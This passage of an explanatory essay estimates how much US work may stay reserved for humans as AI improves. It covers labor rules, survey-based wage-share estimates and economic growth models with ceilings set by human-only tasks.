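Film writers bargained over pay and credit. Under the contract that ended their 2023 strike, a studio couldn't treat AI output as "literary material", the term that determines who gets credit and how much a writer earns. If a producer gave a writer an AI-generated draft to fix, the writer received the fee for an original script instead of the smaller fee for a rewrite. Studios also couldn't force writers to use AI. The contract removed one way to save money with AI-written scripts but didn't ban them.

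### The moral case for human judgment

Susskind describes three reasons why people think humans ought to make certain decisions. The first is accountability, because only a human can be held morally responsible for the outcome. The second draws on Kant's view that humans are rational beings with a unique capacity for moral judgment, which a machine could imitate but not possess. The third, offered by the philosopher John Tasioulas, is solidarity. The judge and the person being judged share a rational nature that both have the chance to exercise, and the judge could have been the one on trial.

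Susskind separates arguments about results, which weaken as machines improve, from arguments purely about process, which don't. The case for accountability combines both. A doctor who fears losing their license may take more care, but this is an argument about results, so it weakens if a machine makes fewer mistakes. A patient harmed by a wrong decision may also feel that a person owes them an explanation and an apology. A more accurate machine would harm fewer patients, but it wouldn't change what the patients it did harm are owed.

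Companies care about accountability because they can be sued. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models and 31 human experts rate how much harm an AI failure would do in 100 work activities, from 1 for a minor inefficiency to 5 for injury or death. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most with one another, the models' ratings averaged 2.51, while those of experts in law, ethics and management averaged 2.86. Gao and Huang attribute the gap to the experts' experience of liability. But on the 49 activities where the models agreed, the same experts gave slightly lower ratings than the models (3.65 compared with 3.80), so fear of liability can't be the whole explanation. Liability can also encourage automation, because a hospital might risk a lawsuit by not using a diagnostic system once it is clearly better than doctors.

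The Kantian and solidarity arguments are harder to defeat by improving the machines, but satisfying them would take more than most laws require. If respect for a defendant requires that another human weigh the case, a judge who approves a machine's sentence in two seconds hasn't shown that respect. Someone who holds this view should want the law to reserve the work itself for humans, not just the signature. Requiring only a signature makes more sense for someone who cares about results and wants a check on a machine that still makes mistakes. That person should be willing to drop the requirement once the check stops catching mistakes.

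*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and says that the article keeps a person from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. The article's exception for consent is easy to reconcile with dignity, since people can choose how others treat them. The exception for decisions authorized by law is harder to reconcile, because it lets a government make people the object of a machine's decision without their consent.

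Susskind expects that even purists will find their position uncomfortable as machines improve. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 30 innocent people in every 1,000 trials, and a machine would wrongly convict one. Someone who insists on human judges then has to justify 29 additional wrongful convictions for the sake of the process.

### How long do the rules last?

Past staffing rules have lasted for very different lengths of time. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a self-propelled vehicle on the road, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and exempted light vehicles from the remaining rules in 1896, just as cars were becoming useful. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own gas in 1951 and kept the ban until 2023. New Jersey has had a similar ban since 1949.

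The burden a rule imposes probably explains much of the difference. Requiring a man with a flag to walk in front of a car makes the car pointless, so everyone who wants a car has a reason to fight the rule. Requiring a gas station attendant adds a few cents to a gallon, and some drivers are glad to stay out of the rain. As machines get better and cheaper, a rule that is now a small burden could become a large one. Few people mind paying for a doctor to review insurance denials if the alternative is a mediocre program, but they might mind a great deal if the doctor caused a week's delay and never changed a decision.

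Regulators can drop a safety rule when the evidence changes. American airliners above a certain weight once had to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. Regulators dropped the weight limit in the 1960s, but the pilots' union still pressed for a third person in the cockpit. In 1981 a presidential task force found that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. The union accepted the finding, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older planes. The two-pilot rule could also be dropped, although an airline that flies abroad would need other countries to accept the change.

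Employers can also pay workers to give up these protections. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast agreed to give up many restrictive work rules in return for $29 million in pensions and other guarantees. The agreement cleared the way for container shipping, which needed far fewer workers. Contracts are in this sense the least durable way to reserve work for humans, because they expire and the two sides can agree on a price for ending the protection. Railroad firemen fared worse than the dockworkers. They stayed on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, until 1963, when an arbitration board created by Congress let railroads cut about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards.

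Professions often campaign for laws that reserve work for them. The California Medical Association sponsored the state's law on coverage denials, social workers backed the Illinois therapy law, and pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. These groups may be right about safety, but they would have a reason to make the same argument even if they were wrong, because the rules protect their work. Their opponents also have a financial interest, since insurers and airlines would save money without the rules, and each company would gain more than any single patient or passenger would lose.

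Article 22 shows how lawmakers can weaken a rule without repealing it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that national governments' first compromise text seemed to have dropped this change, and a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, still describes a right with exceptions. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments settled their position on October 21. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the existing article stays in force in the meantime.

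Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can automate most of its important decisions about people without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as those people can contest the result and get a human to intervene. This means a human need not be involved until after the decision, and then only if the person affected complains.

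When rules differ from place to place, companies have a reason to move work to wherever the rules are weakest, if the work can be moved. A chatbot company can leave Illinois and keep its customers in Utah. In January 2026 Utah also let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors had checked the first 250 in each class of drugs. If patients there come to no harm, doctors in other states will find it harder to argue that every renewal needs their signature. Ports on the East and Gulf coasts have less freedom to compete in this way, because one dockworkers' contract covers harbors from Maine to Texas. Shippers can still use the West Coast, where Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals.

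A constitution offers the strongest protection for work reserved for humans. The Sixth Amendment gives Americans accused of serious crimes the right to a jury, and changing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. But defendants can waive this right. Only about 2% of federal criminal defendants went to trial in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center, and nearly all the others pleaded guilty or had their cases dismissed. Companies in a contract dispute can avoid both judges and juries by agreeing to arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The system evaluates the claims and drafts the award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

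## How large is the human-only share?

Estimates of how much American work is reserved for humans range from roughly zero to nearly a third of all jobs. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things, not because they disagree about what machines can do.

Trammell gives the smallest figure, writing in a comment on Imas's essay that the share of spending on human performers is still about zero. The Forethought essay's figures for US arts, entertainment and recreation are hardly larger, at 1.1% of GDP in total and less than 0.6% in wages. Measuring those wages as a share of all pay instead of GDP roughly doubles the figure, to a little over 1%, because about half of GDP goes to pay. The sector is also a rough proxy for human-only work. It includes casinos and golf courses, where many customers wouldn't mind being served by a machine, and leaves out priests, therapists and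 pianists on hotel payrolls.

Imas says that relational sectors such as education, care and hospitality employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. The essay doesn't itemize this figure, but seven broad groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) come close to it: education, health practitioners, health support, community and social service, personal care, food service, and arts, sports and media. Together they had 48.5 million of the country's 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, or 31%. These groups include many people whose work no customer insists that a human do, including 477,450 dishwashers and 41,550 medical transcriptionists.

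Friis and Riley's 12% is a share of occupations and doesn't account for how many people work in each. Official statistics list 4.3 million home health and personal care aides but only 2,120 astronomers. The survey also supports a much higher figure. According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), the public is ambivalent about automating nearly 42% of occupations, including nuclear reactor operators and bakers, even if AI did the work better and more cheaply. But people who are merely unsure about robot bakers would probably still eat bread made by robots.

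*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers instead of the public and found that they felt positive about automating 46.1% of their own tasks. Employers can usually automate tasks that their staff would like to keep, so the other 53.9% should not be counted as reserved for humans.

### The five most protected occupations

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists the occupations at the top of Friis and Riley's repugnance scale. To show how large these occupations are, the table uses official data to multiply the number of jobs in each by its average annual pay.

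| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 57,200 | $66,860 | $3.8 billion |
| Childcare workers | 518,910 | $35,030 | $18.2 billion |
| Marriage and family therapists | 66,740 | $76,960 | $5.1 billion |
| Administrative law judges | 16,370 | $125,990 | $2.1 billion |
| Athletes | 15,070 | $206,180 | $3.1 billion |
| All five | 674,290 | $47,910 | $32.3 billion |
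| All US occupations | 155.5 million | $69,770 | $10.85 trillion |

The five occupations make up 0.5% of the 940 in the survey, 0.4% of jobs and 0.3% of wages. Adding funeral directors and fine artists, whom the public also wants to protect, barely changes the wage figure. Adding registered nurses would raise it far more, because they alone earn 3.2% of all wages, over ten times as much as the five occupations combined. The human-only share therefore depends mostly on whether a few very large occupations are included, and hardly at all on small ones such as clergy or athletes.

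The table also shows that weighting can reverse a conclusion. Friis and Riley report that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more. Average pay across the five occupations is $102,204, well above the national average, if each occupation counts equally, but only $47,910 if each worker does, because three quarters of the workers look after children.

The official figures miss many people in the jobs that matter here. They exclude the self-employed and people who work for private households. They list fewer than 49,000 musicians, singers, composers and music directors, while Ozimek counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers. They also undercount clergy, because the survey draws its sample from unemployment insurance records and US law exempts churches from that insurance. Even with ten times as many clergy at the same pay, though, the five occupations would earn only about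 0.6% of wages.

Childcare shows that the errors can go in both directions. Data USA's *Childcare workers* puts the workforce at 686,077 in 2024, about a third more than the official survey, presumably because it includes nannies and people who run a daycare at home. But it puts their average pay at $22,370, so its total wage bill is smaller, at $15.3 billion. Part of the reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, as if everyone worked full time.

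### Dividing a job into parts

Counting whole occupations is in principle the wrong way to measure the human-only share, because very few jobs consist entirely of reserved tasks. The public seems to recognize this. The SUFE article reports that 94% of respondents favored using today's AI to help people with their work. Many of those respondents would presumably object to AI replacing workers.

Registered nurses earn $101,420 a year on average. If 30% of a nurse's paid time went to contact that patients want from a human, such as comforting someone before an operation or explaining bad news to a family, her job would add $30,426 to the human-only share instead of $101,420. The rest of her time would go to charting, checking doses, changing dressings and fetching supplies, which patients would let a good enough machine do. For all 3.4 million registered nurses, the total would be $103 billion,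 or 0.9% of US wages, compared with 3.2% if the whole job counted. The 30% is only an illustration, and no study supports it.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge whose reserved part is only the decision. Judges and magistrates earn $143,830 on average. If deciding takes 10% of a judge's time (again an illustration) and machines may do all the reading, research and drafting, each judge adds $14,383 to the human-only total. All 24,030 of them add $346 million, which is negligible in an economy of this size. If the law also requires judges to sit through hearings, and hearings take another 40% of their time, the total is five times as high.

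Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, have a method that could replace these invented percentages. They used a language model to split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and to estimate how much of the task's time each one takes. For tax preparers, the task of preparing a return becomes gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission. Language models then judge whether a person keeps the advantage on each subtask. The human part of a task is the sum of

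time share of the subtask × 1 if a person keeps the advantage, or 0 if not.

If a tax preparer spends 5% of their time authorizing the return and 20% talking to the client, the human-only share is 5% when only the authorization requires a person. It rises to 25% when clients also insist on talking to a person.

But Dominski and colleagues measured exposure to AI rather than reservation, and their question allows four reasons for a human advantage: physical presence, interpersonal trust, legal or institutional authority, and expert judgment that is hard to put into words. Trust and authority can be grounds for reserving a task, but physical presence and expert judgment often just mean that machines aren't good enough yet. Adding up all four would overstate the human-only share. One could separate them by applying the test of a perfect, free machine to each subtask. Asking patients and clients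 would also be better than relying on a language model, which can only estimate what they would refuse.

Time is an imperfect way to divide a job even with good data. A nurse often comforts a patient while putting in a drip, so the two tasks happen at the same time. If a robot put in the drip, the patient might still want the nurse there for just as long.

Dividing pay in proportion to time also assumes that every hour is worth the same. A nurse is paid partly for her ability to spot dangerous drug interactions. If a machine did that, a hospital could hire someone with less training to keep patients company. Nursing assistants earn $42,700 on average, so at their pay the same 30% of a nurse's hours would cost $12,810 instead of $30,426. A judge's human-only hours are probably worth more than a proportional share of the salary, because much of the salary pays for the authority to decide.

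### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimate below counts only the five occupations at the top of the repugnance scale. The high estimate counts everyone in the seven groups that approximate Imas's relational sectors, plus legal occupations, to include some of the work reserved only by law. The middle estimate covers the same groups but assumes that an average of 30% of their work is reserved, which might be none of a dishwasher's work and most of a hospice nurse's.

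| Estimate | Occupations counted | Part of each job counted | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clergy, childcare workers, marriage and family therapists, administrative law judges, athletes | All | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Middle | Seven relational groups and legal occupations | 30%, as an illustration | 10% | 9% |
| High | The same as in the middle estimate | All | 32% | 29% |

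The low estimate is almost certainly too low, even though it includes work that doesn't need a human, such as the hours childcare workers spend on laundry. It assumes that nobody would insist on a human teacher, nurse or musician. The high estimate is even less plausible. More than a quarter of its jobs are in food service, including 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, whose customers mostly care about getting their food rather than who serves it.

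The true share is probably nearer the middle estimate, but that estimate depends on the assumption that, on average, 30% of each job is reserved for humans. If the true average were 10%, the human-only share would be 3% of wages, and if it were 50%, the share would be 15%. Because this fraction is the most important number in the estimate, a single figure for the share is incomplete without it.

None of the three estimates includes work that the law reserves for humans in other parts of the economy, such as flying an airliner. Management could matter more than any of that work. Managers earn 15% of all US wages. If laws or shareholders required a human to make the decisions that somebody must answer for, and those decisions took a tenth of managers' time, the human-only share would rise by 1.5 percentage points, five times the low estimate. Decisions like signing off on a budget, which few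 people would call sacred, could easily account for a larger share of wages than the work people do call sacred.

### Which weight for which question?

A share of occupations is useful for studying public opinion. A politician could use it to estimate how many professions might win popular support if they asked for protection from AI. But it is almost useless for measuring employment, and it changes whenever statisticians split one job title into two.

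To estimate how many people could keep their present jobs, it makes sense to count workers, but this is difficult when reserved tasks take up only part of a worker's time. If ten nurses each spend 30% of their time on reserved contact with patients, all ten jobs might survive in a changed form, or three might survive and seven disappear. Counting hours avoids this problem and is the best measure of whether there will be enough work for everyone. But it is a poor guide to income, because it treats an hour of a surgeon's time as equal to an hour of a babysitter's.

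Wages are the right weight for measuring how much of the nation's income people earn from reserved work, and they match the base-year weights in Davidson's takeoff model. Spending is better for measuring how much of a household's budget goes to purchases that require a human. Spending also includes the cost of halls and equipment, which is one reason Trammell's 1.1% of GDP is nearly double the sector's wage bill.

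All of these measures leave out unpaid and barely paid work unless someone adds the hours separately. Jury service, for example, isn't an occupation in the employment statistics, and the fee is tiny. The largest omission is probably the time parents spend with their own children.

### Why the share will move

Today's human-only share is measured in jobs that still mix reserved tasks with ordinary ones. Once machines take over the ordinary part of nursing, the share could depend on how many nurses hospitals keep, even if patients' wishes and nurses' pay stay the same. Hospitals might keep 30% of their nurses, who would spend all their time on contact with patients. The reserved wage bill would then stay at $103 billion, or 0.9% of today's total wages. Hospitals might instead keep every nurse and give patients more than three times as much attention. In that case, nursing's whole $343 billion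 wage bill would go to reserved work, which is 3.2% of today's total wages.

The share will also change if legislators rewrite the rules, people get used to machines, or richer households spend more of their money on human company.

An occupation reserved for humans can shrink even without automation. Data USA counted 917,229 childcare workers in 2014 and 686,077 in 2024, a fall of 25% that robots did not cause. Parents who would never leave a child with a machine can still have fewer children, ask a grandmother to help, or stay at home themselves.

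## How far does a human-only share limit output?

Suppose people keep a tenth of all work for humans, and machines eventually do the rest in unlimited quantities. Output might then stop growing at 10 times its present level or at 1,000 times, or it might never stop growing. This depends on how well extra machine work makes up for scarce human work, and on what workers do after machines take their old jobs.

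### The ceiling

Economists often combine many tasks into one measure of output with a formula like this:

*Y* = [(1 − *h*) × *M*^*r* + *h* × *H*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

*Y* is total output and *h* is the human-only share, weighted by initial spending. *M* is the output of each ordinary task, which machines take over, and *H* is the output of each reserved task. Both start at 1, so *Y* starts at 1 too. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*), so *r* is negative when the elasticity is below 1.

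A negative power turns a large number into a small one, so the machine term shrinks as machines produce more. Take *h* = 0.1 and *r* = −0.5. When *M* rises from 1 to 100, *M*^*r* falls from 1 to 0.1, the sum in the brackets falls from 1 to 0.19, and output rises to about 28. If *M* grows without limit, the machine term vanishes and output approaches

*Y* = *h*^(1/*r*) × *H*.

With *H* still at 1, that is 100.

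This calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. In an economy of 100 workers, 10 do reserved tasks at the start. When machines take over everything else, the other 90 can join them, and if they are equally good at the work, each reserved task gets ten times as much labor. In general, *H* rises to 1/*h*, which lifts the ceiling to *h*^(1/*r* − 1), or 1,000 in the example.

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of starting output.

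| Elasticity | Displaced workers | *h* = 20% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle or moved | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 0.67 (*r* = −0.5) | Idle | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.67 (*r* = −0.5) | Moved | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 (*r* = −1) | Idle | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 (*r* = −1) | Moved | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.3 (*r* = −2.33) | Idle | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 (*r* = −2.33) | Moved | 10 | 27 | 72 |
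| 0 (fixed proportions) | Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Moved | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Davidson's best guess in 2023 was *r* = −0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3, which cuts the ceiling for a 10% share from 1,000 to 27. With fixed proportions, each unit of output requires a set amount of every input, so better machines help only by freeing people to do more reserved work.

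At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *M*^(1 − *h*) × *H*^*h*, and output has no ceiling. If *h* is 10% and nobody moves, a thousandfold increase in *M* raises output about 500-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it about 250,000-fold.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to *h*. With *r* = −0.5 and full movement of workers, the low estimate of the human-only share (0.3% of wages) implies a ceiling of about 37 million, the middle estimate (9%) about 1,400, and the high estimate (29%) about 41.

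### How many workers could move?

Full movement is an optimistic assumption, because many displaced accountants would make poor therapists or pianists. If the 90 newcomers in the example were half as good as the 10 people already there, *H* would rise to 5.5 instead of 10, and the ceiling would be 550.

Some reserved work can't absorb many more people. A school could halve its class sizes by hiring more teachers, but a trial with 120 jurors would not be ten times as good as one with 12. People may also prefer to work less. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people naturally work less as they get richer, and calls this a good thing. If everyone in the example worked half as many hours, *H* and the ceiling would both halve.

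Worker movement between tasks affects other estimates too. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a calculation in which AI makes the remote workforce 1,000 times larger. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on how far workers move into other tasks. At an elasticity of 10, which Barnett treats as the optimistic case, it rises by a factor of 300.

Barnett based the elasticities on the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic. That shift provides little evidence about reserved work, because a manager who is happy to hold a meeting by video may still want a human nurse. There doesn't seem to be any direct estimate of the elasticity between reserved tasks and everything else, even though it affects the ceiling more than any other number.

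### Fast growth under a ceiling

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast an economy can grow before reaching it. Average income in the United States has grown about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). At that rate, output would take about 350 years to rise a thousandfold, compared with 38 years at 20% a year.

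Growth slows before output reaches the ceiling. Suppose *h* is 10%, *r* is −0.5, every displaced worker has moved, and machine output *M* starts at 1 and doubles each year. After ten years, total output is 280 times its original level, and it grows by another 35% in the following year. After 20 years, it is 947 times the original level and grows by only 1.6% in the following year.

If the ceiling on output is low, the period of fast growth is short. At an elasticity of 0.3 with displaced workers idle, output growing 20% a year would reach the ceiling of 2.7 times its starting level in a little over five years.

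The ceiling on output can rise if the population grows or people get better at reserved work, such as when a therapist learns to help patients in fewer sessions. But if the ceiling rises 0.5% a year, long-run growth can be only 0.5% a year, however fast machines improve.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a very different conclusion about the long run, in which output grows as fast as computing power and has no ceiling. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gets this result by assuming that machines can eventually do every kind of work. The amount of each kind that the economy completes is

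*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the computing power devoted to the work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. If *α* is 50, then 100 units of computing power do the work of two people. If machines can't do the work at all, *α* is infinite. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total computing power grows without limit.

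The first of these assumptions rules out permanently reserved tasks. Restrepo acknowledges that people may want a "human touch", but thinks enough computing power could make up for its absence. He suggests that few people would choose a human therapist over an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. Such a system might be too expensive to use, but that would only mean that *α* is high.

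This is a good argument about therapy, where better results can outweigh a preference for a human, but a bad one about confession or a piano recital, where people want a human and more computing power doesn't bring a robot any closer to being one.

Restrepo also distinguishes between two kinds of work:

- *Bottleneck work* must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, science, decision making and national security.
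- *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while output grows, without its price rising without limit. His examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until using computing power for it was worthwhile. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this once computing power is plentiful enough.

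Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose that replacing an hour of anyone's labor takes 50 units of computing power, and that each unit produces $2 of output. Each worker then earns $100 an hour, and 100 workers are equivalent to 5,000 units. If the economy also has 5,000 units of computing power, labor gets half of all income. If computing power grows to 495,000 units, labor gets 1%, though each worker still earns $100 an hour.

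In Restrepo's model, humans can keep doing all of the supplementary work, but their wages stay below the cost of automating it, since otherwise someone would. Wages therefore level off as computing power grows, and labor's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they have no reason to accept less in total. Restrepo acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that the zone would need land and energy that machines might also need. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that the relevant starting point is today's economy, which is already partly automated, and that going from there to full automation might not benefit workers.

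The path to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the scarce resource, firms automate gradually and wages adjust gradually. If slow progress in algorithms holds automation back, workers can earn high wages until machines can do the workers' last remaining task, and then wages fall suddenly.

These results concern a distant limit. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain can perform between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains together can do between 80,000 and 8 million times as much as all computers. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the brains.

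### If a task stays reserved forever

Restrepo's results can be tested by keeping *α* infinite for one task.

Suppose first that the task is supplementary. Audiences value each recital as much as three units of machine-made goods, however many goods they already have. Ten recitals then add 30 to output every year. If machine output rises from 100 to 100,000, total output rises from 130 to 100,030. Output still eventually grows as fast as computing power, and the labor share still approaches zero. Only the limit on wages changes, because computing power can't replace the pianist and pay therefore depends on what the audience thinks a recital is worth.

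Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what makes sport valuable. They propose a weaker definition of AGI, under which machines need only do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit, and these need not include playing in the World Cup.

If the reserved task is a bottleneck, the results depend on the elasticity. The table assumes that all workers do reserved work and that neither their number nor their skill increases.

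| Reserved task | Output | Pay for reserved work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary | Eventually grows as fast as machine output | Levels off | Approaches 0 |
| Bottleneck, elasticity below 1 | Levels off at the ceiling | Rises, then levels off | Approaches 100% |
| Bottleneck, elasticity of 1 | Grows more slowly than machine output | Rises without limit | Settles at *h* |
| Bottleneck, elasticity above 1 | Eventually grows as fast as machine output | Rises without limit, but more slowly than output | Approaches 0 |

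Reserving bottleneck work for humans therefore doesn't always cap output. But it always contradicts at least one of Restrepo's conclusions, because either pay rises without limit, output stops growing, or both behave differently than in his model.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out the case with an elasticity of 1. Bara is interested in physical work, which often takes far more computing power to automate than reasoning does, and assumes that machines can never do some of it. If *β* is the weight of that work in the economy, the labor share settles at *β* instead of zero. Output grows at

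(1 − *β*) × growth in computing power + *β* × (growth in the workforce + growth in workers' productivity).

If *β* is 10%, computing power grows 20% a year, and the workforce and its productivity stay constant, output grows about 18% a year forever. Reserving a tenth of the economy for humans would then lower growth by about two percentage points.

Bara's labor share result is fragile. It holds only if the elasticity is exactly 1. With a fixed workforce and unlimited computing power, a slightly lower elasticity would push the labor share toward 100%, and a slightly higher one toward zero. The result also requires *α* to be infinite. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes 10 million times as much computing power to automate as cognitive work, but this only postpones its automation from year 12 to year 92, after which the labor share falls to zero.

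A robot could presumably rewire a house eventually. Reserved work is a better reason for an infinite *α*, because adding computing power doesn't remove the restriction.

### Which reserved tasks are bottlenecks?

The formula for the ceiling treats all reserved tasks as bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 1 or less, output is zero if people do no reserved work. This can't be literally true of concerts and church services. In 2020 many governments closed concert halls and churches for months, and those countries' economies kept producing plenty that people valued.

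On a more careful reading, the formula describes how people value the last few units of each thing. In the example with a ceiling of 100, machines can still make unlimited numbers of cars even though pianists are scarce. But the benefit people get from having ever more cars and the same number of recitals levels off, so *Y* in this case measures satisfaction rather than physical production.

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's production function combines two steps, turning work into goods and then goods into welfare. They doubt that it captures consumption well, because people tend to shift their spending toward things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Whether people shift it toward human work is a separate empirical question.

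Reserving work for humans limits physical production only if some of that work is in the supply chain. For example, the law might require a licensed engineer to approve every new power plant. If each approval takes 100 hours, 1,000 engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year can approve 20,000 plants a year, even if robots could build a million. The rule would limit energy production much less if robots could build bigger plants, since each approval would then cover more electricity.

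This sort of bottleneck is probably the more serious one for growth, but a rule that delays 980,000 power plants a year is unlikely to last. Nobody can repeal a preference for human pianists, but a shortage of pianists wouldn't stop people from enjoying everything else.

### Weak links

The idea that a few hard-to-improve tasks can hold back a whole economy predates the current debate about AI. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of economic development is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The name reflects the theory's premise that one bad part can ruin a complicated product, however good the other parts are.

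Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes it, AI could replace people in generating ideas, but the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth, a problem they called "bottlenecks". They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

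Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. Their examples include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a building and playing professional sports. Only some of these are reserved tasks. Rewiring a building is not, because people wouldn't mind if a robot did it.

Their formula for making some tasks infinitely productive is the same as the formula for the ceiling with displaced workers idle. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output rises to

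[1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

times its original level, where *σ* is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer, and with 0.3 it would add less than 1%. Cognitive labor receives perhaps a third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by just under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

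These numbers seem surprisingly small, partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If they raised the output of all the remaining tasks by half, the gain from automating cognitive labor would be almost 80%. That may be too optimistic, since many programmers would not make good electricians, but assuming that displaced workers never work again is too pessimistic.

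### What Jones and Tonetti project

Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation contributed to past growth. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and rate how automated each one was in different years. On this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then combined these figures with official data on output, wages and capital.

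They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain.

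The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the main weak link in their results, and put the minimum lead across sectors at five points instead of three.

In one model of the future, machines can take over both ordinary production and the discovery of new ideas. The model has two versions, which make different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

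If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth speeds up very slowly. In the March 2026 version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at the current growth rate. The January draft put the gain at 19%.

If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. The model no longer describes a real economy once income is infinite, but the result shows that a permanent human-only share makes an enormous difference to its forecast.

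Later figures are higher, with growth reaching 13% in the fast case in Jones's slides from May 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040 and gives the elasticity in the newer version as 0.2. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that replacing half of all economic inputs with AI would raise GDP by 19%, which is what the formula gives at the same elasticity.

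### When a permanent share starts to matter

Jones and Tonetti compare three long-run possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If machines improve at the private business rate, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

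The delay is long because the ceiling is far above current income. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did about 19% of tasks in 2023, so a fall to 3% would let them concentrate on less than a sixth as many. Their formulas imply that this could raise income per person about 18-fold, before counting any improvement in the workers. At 2% annual growth, that rise would take about 145 years.

With faster machines, the same ceiling would start to matter within decades. Even then, knowing that a small share of work is reserved for humans would help very little in predicting growth over the next few years. Most of the delay in Jones and Tonetti's projections comes from tasks that machines haven't taken over yet. Jones argues that a large acceleration can't happen until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, whether or not any of them stay human forever.

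### The case for faster growth

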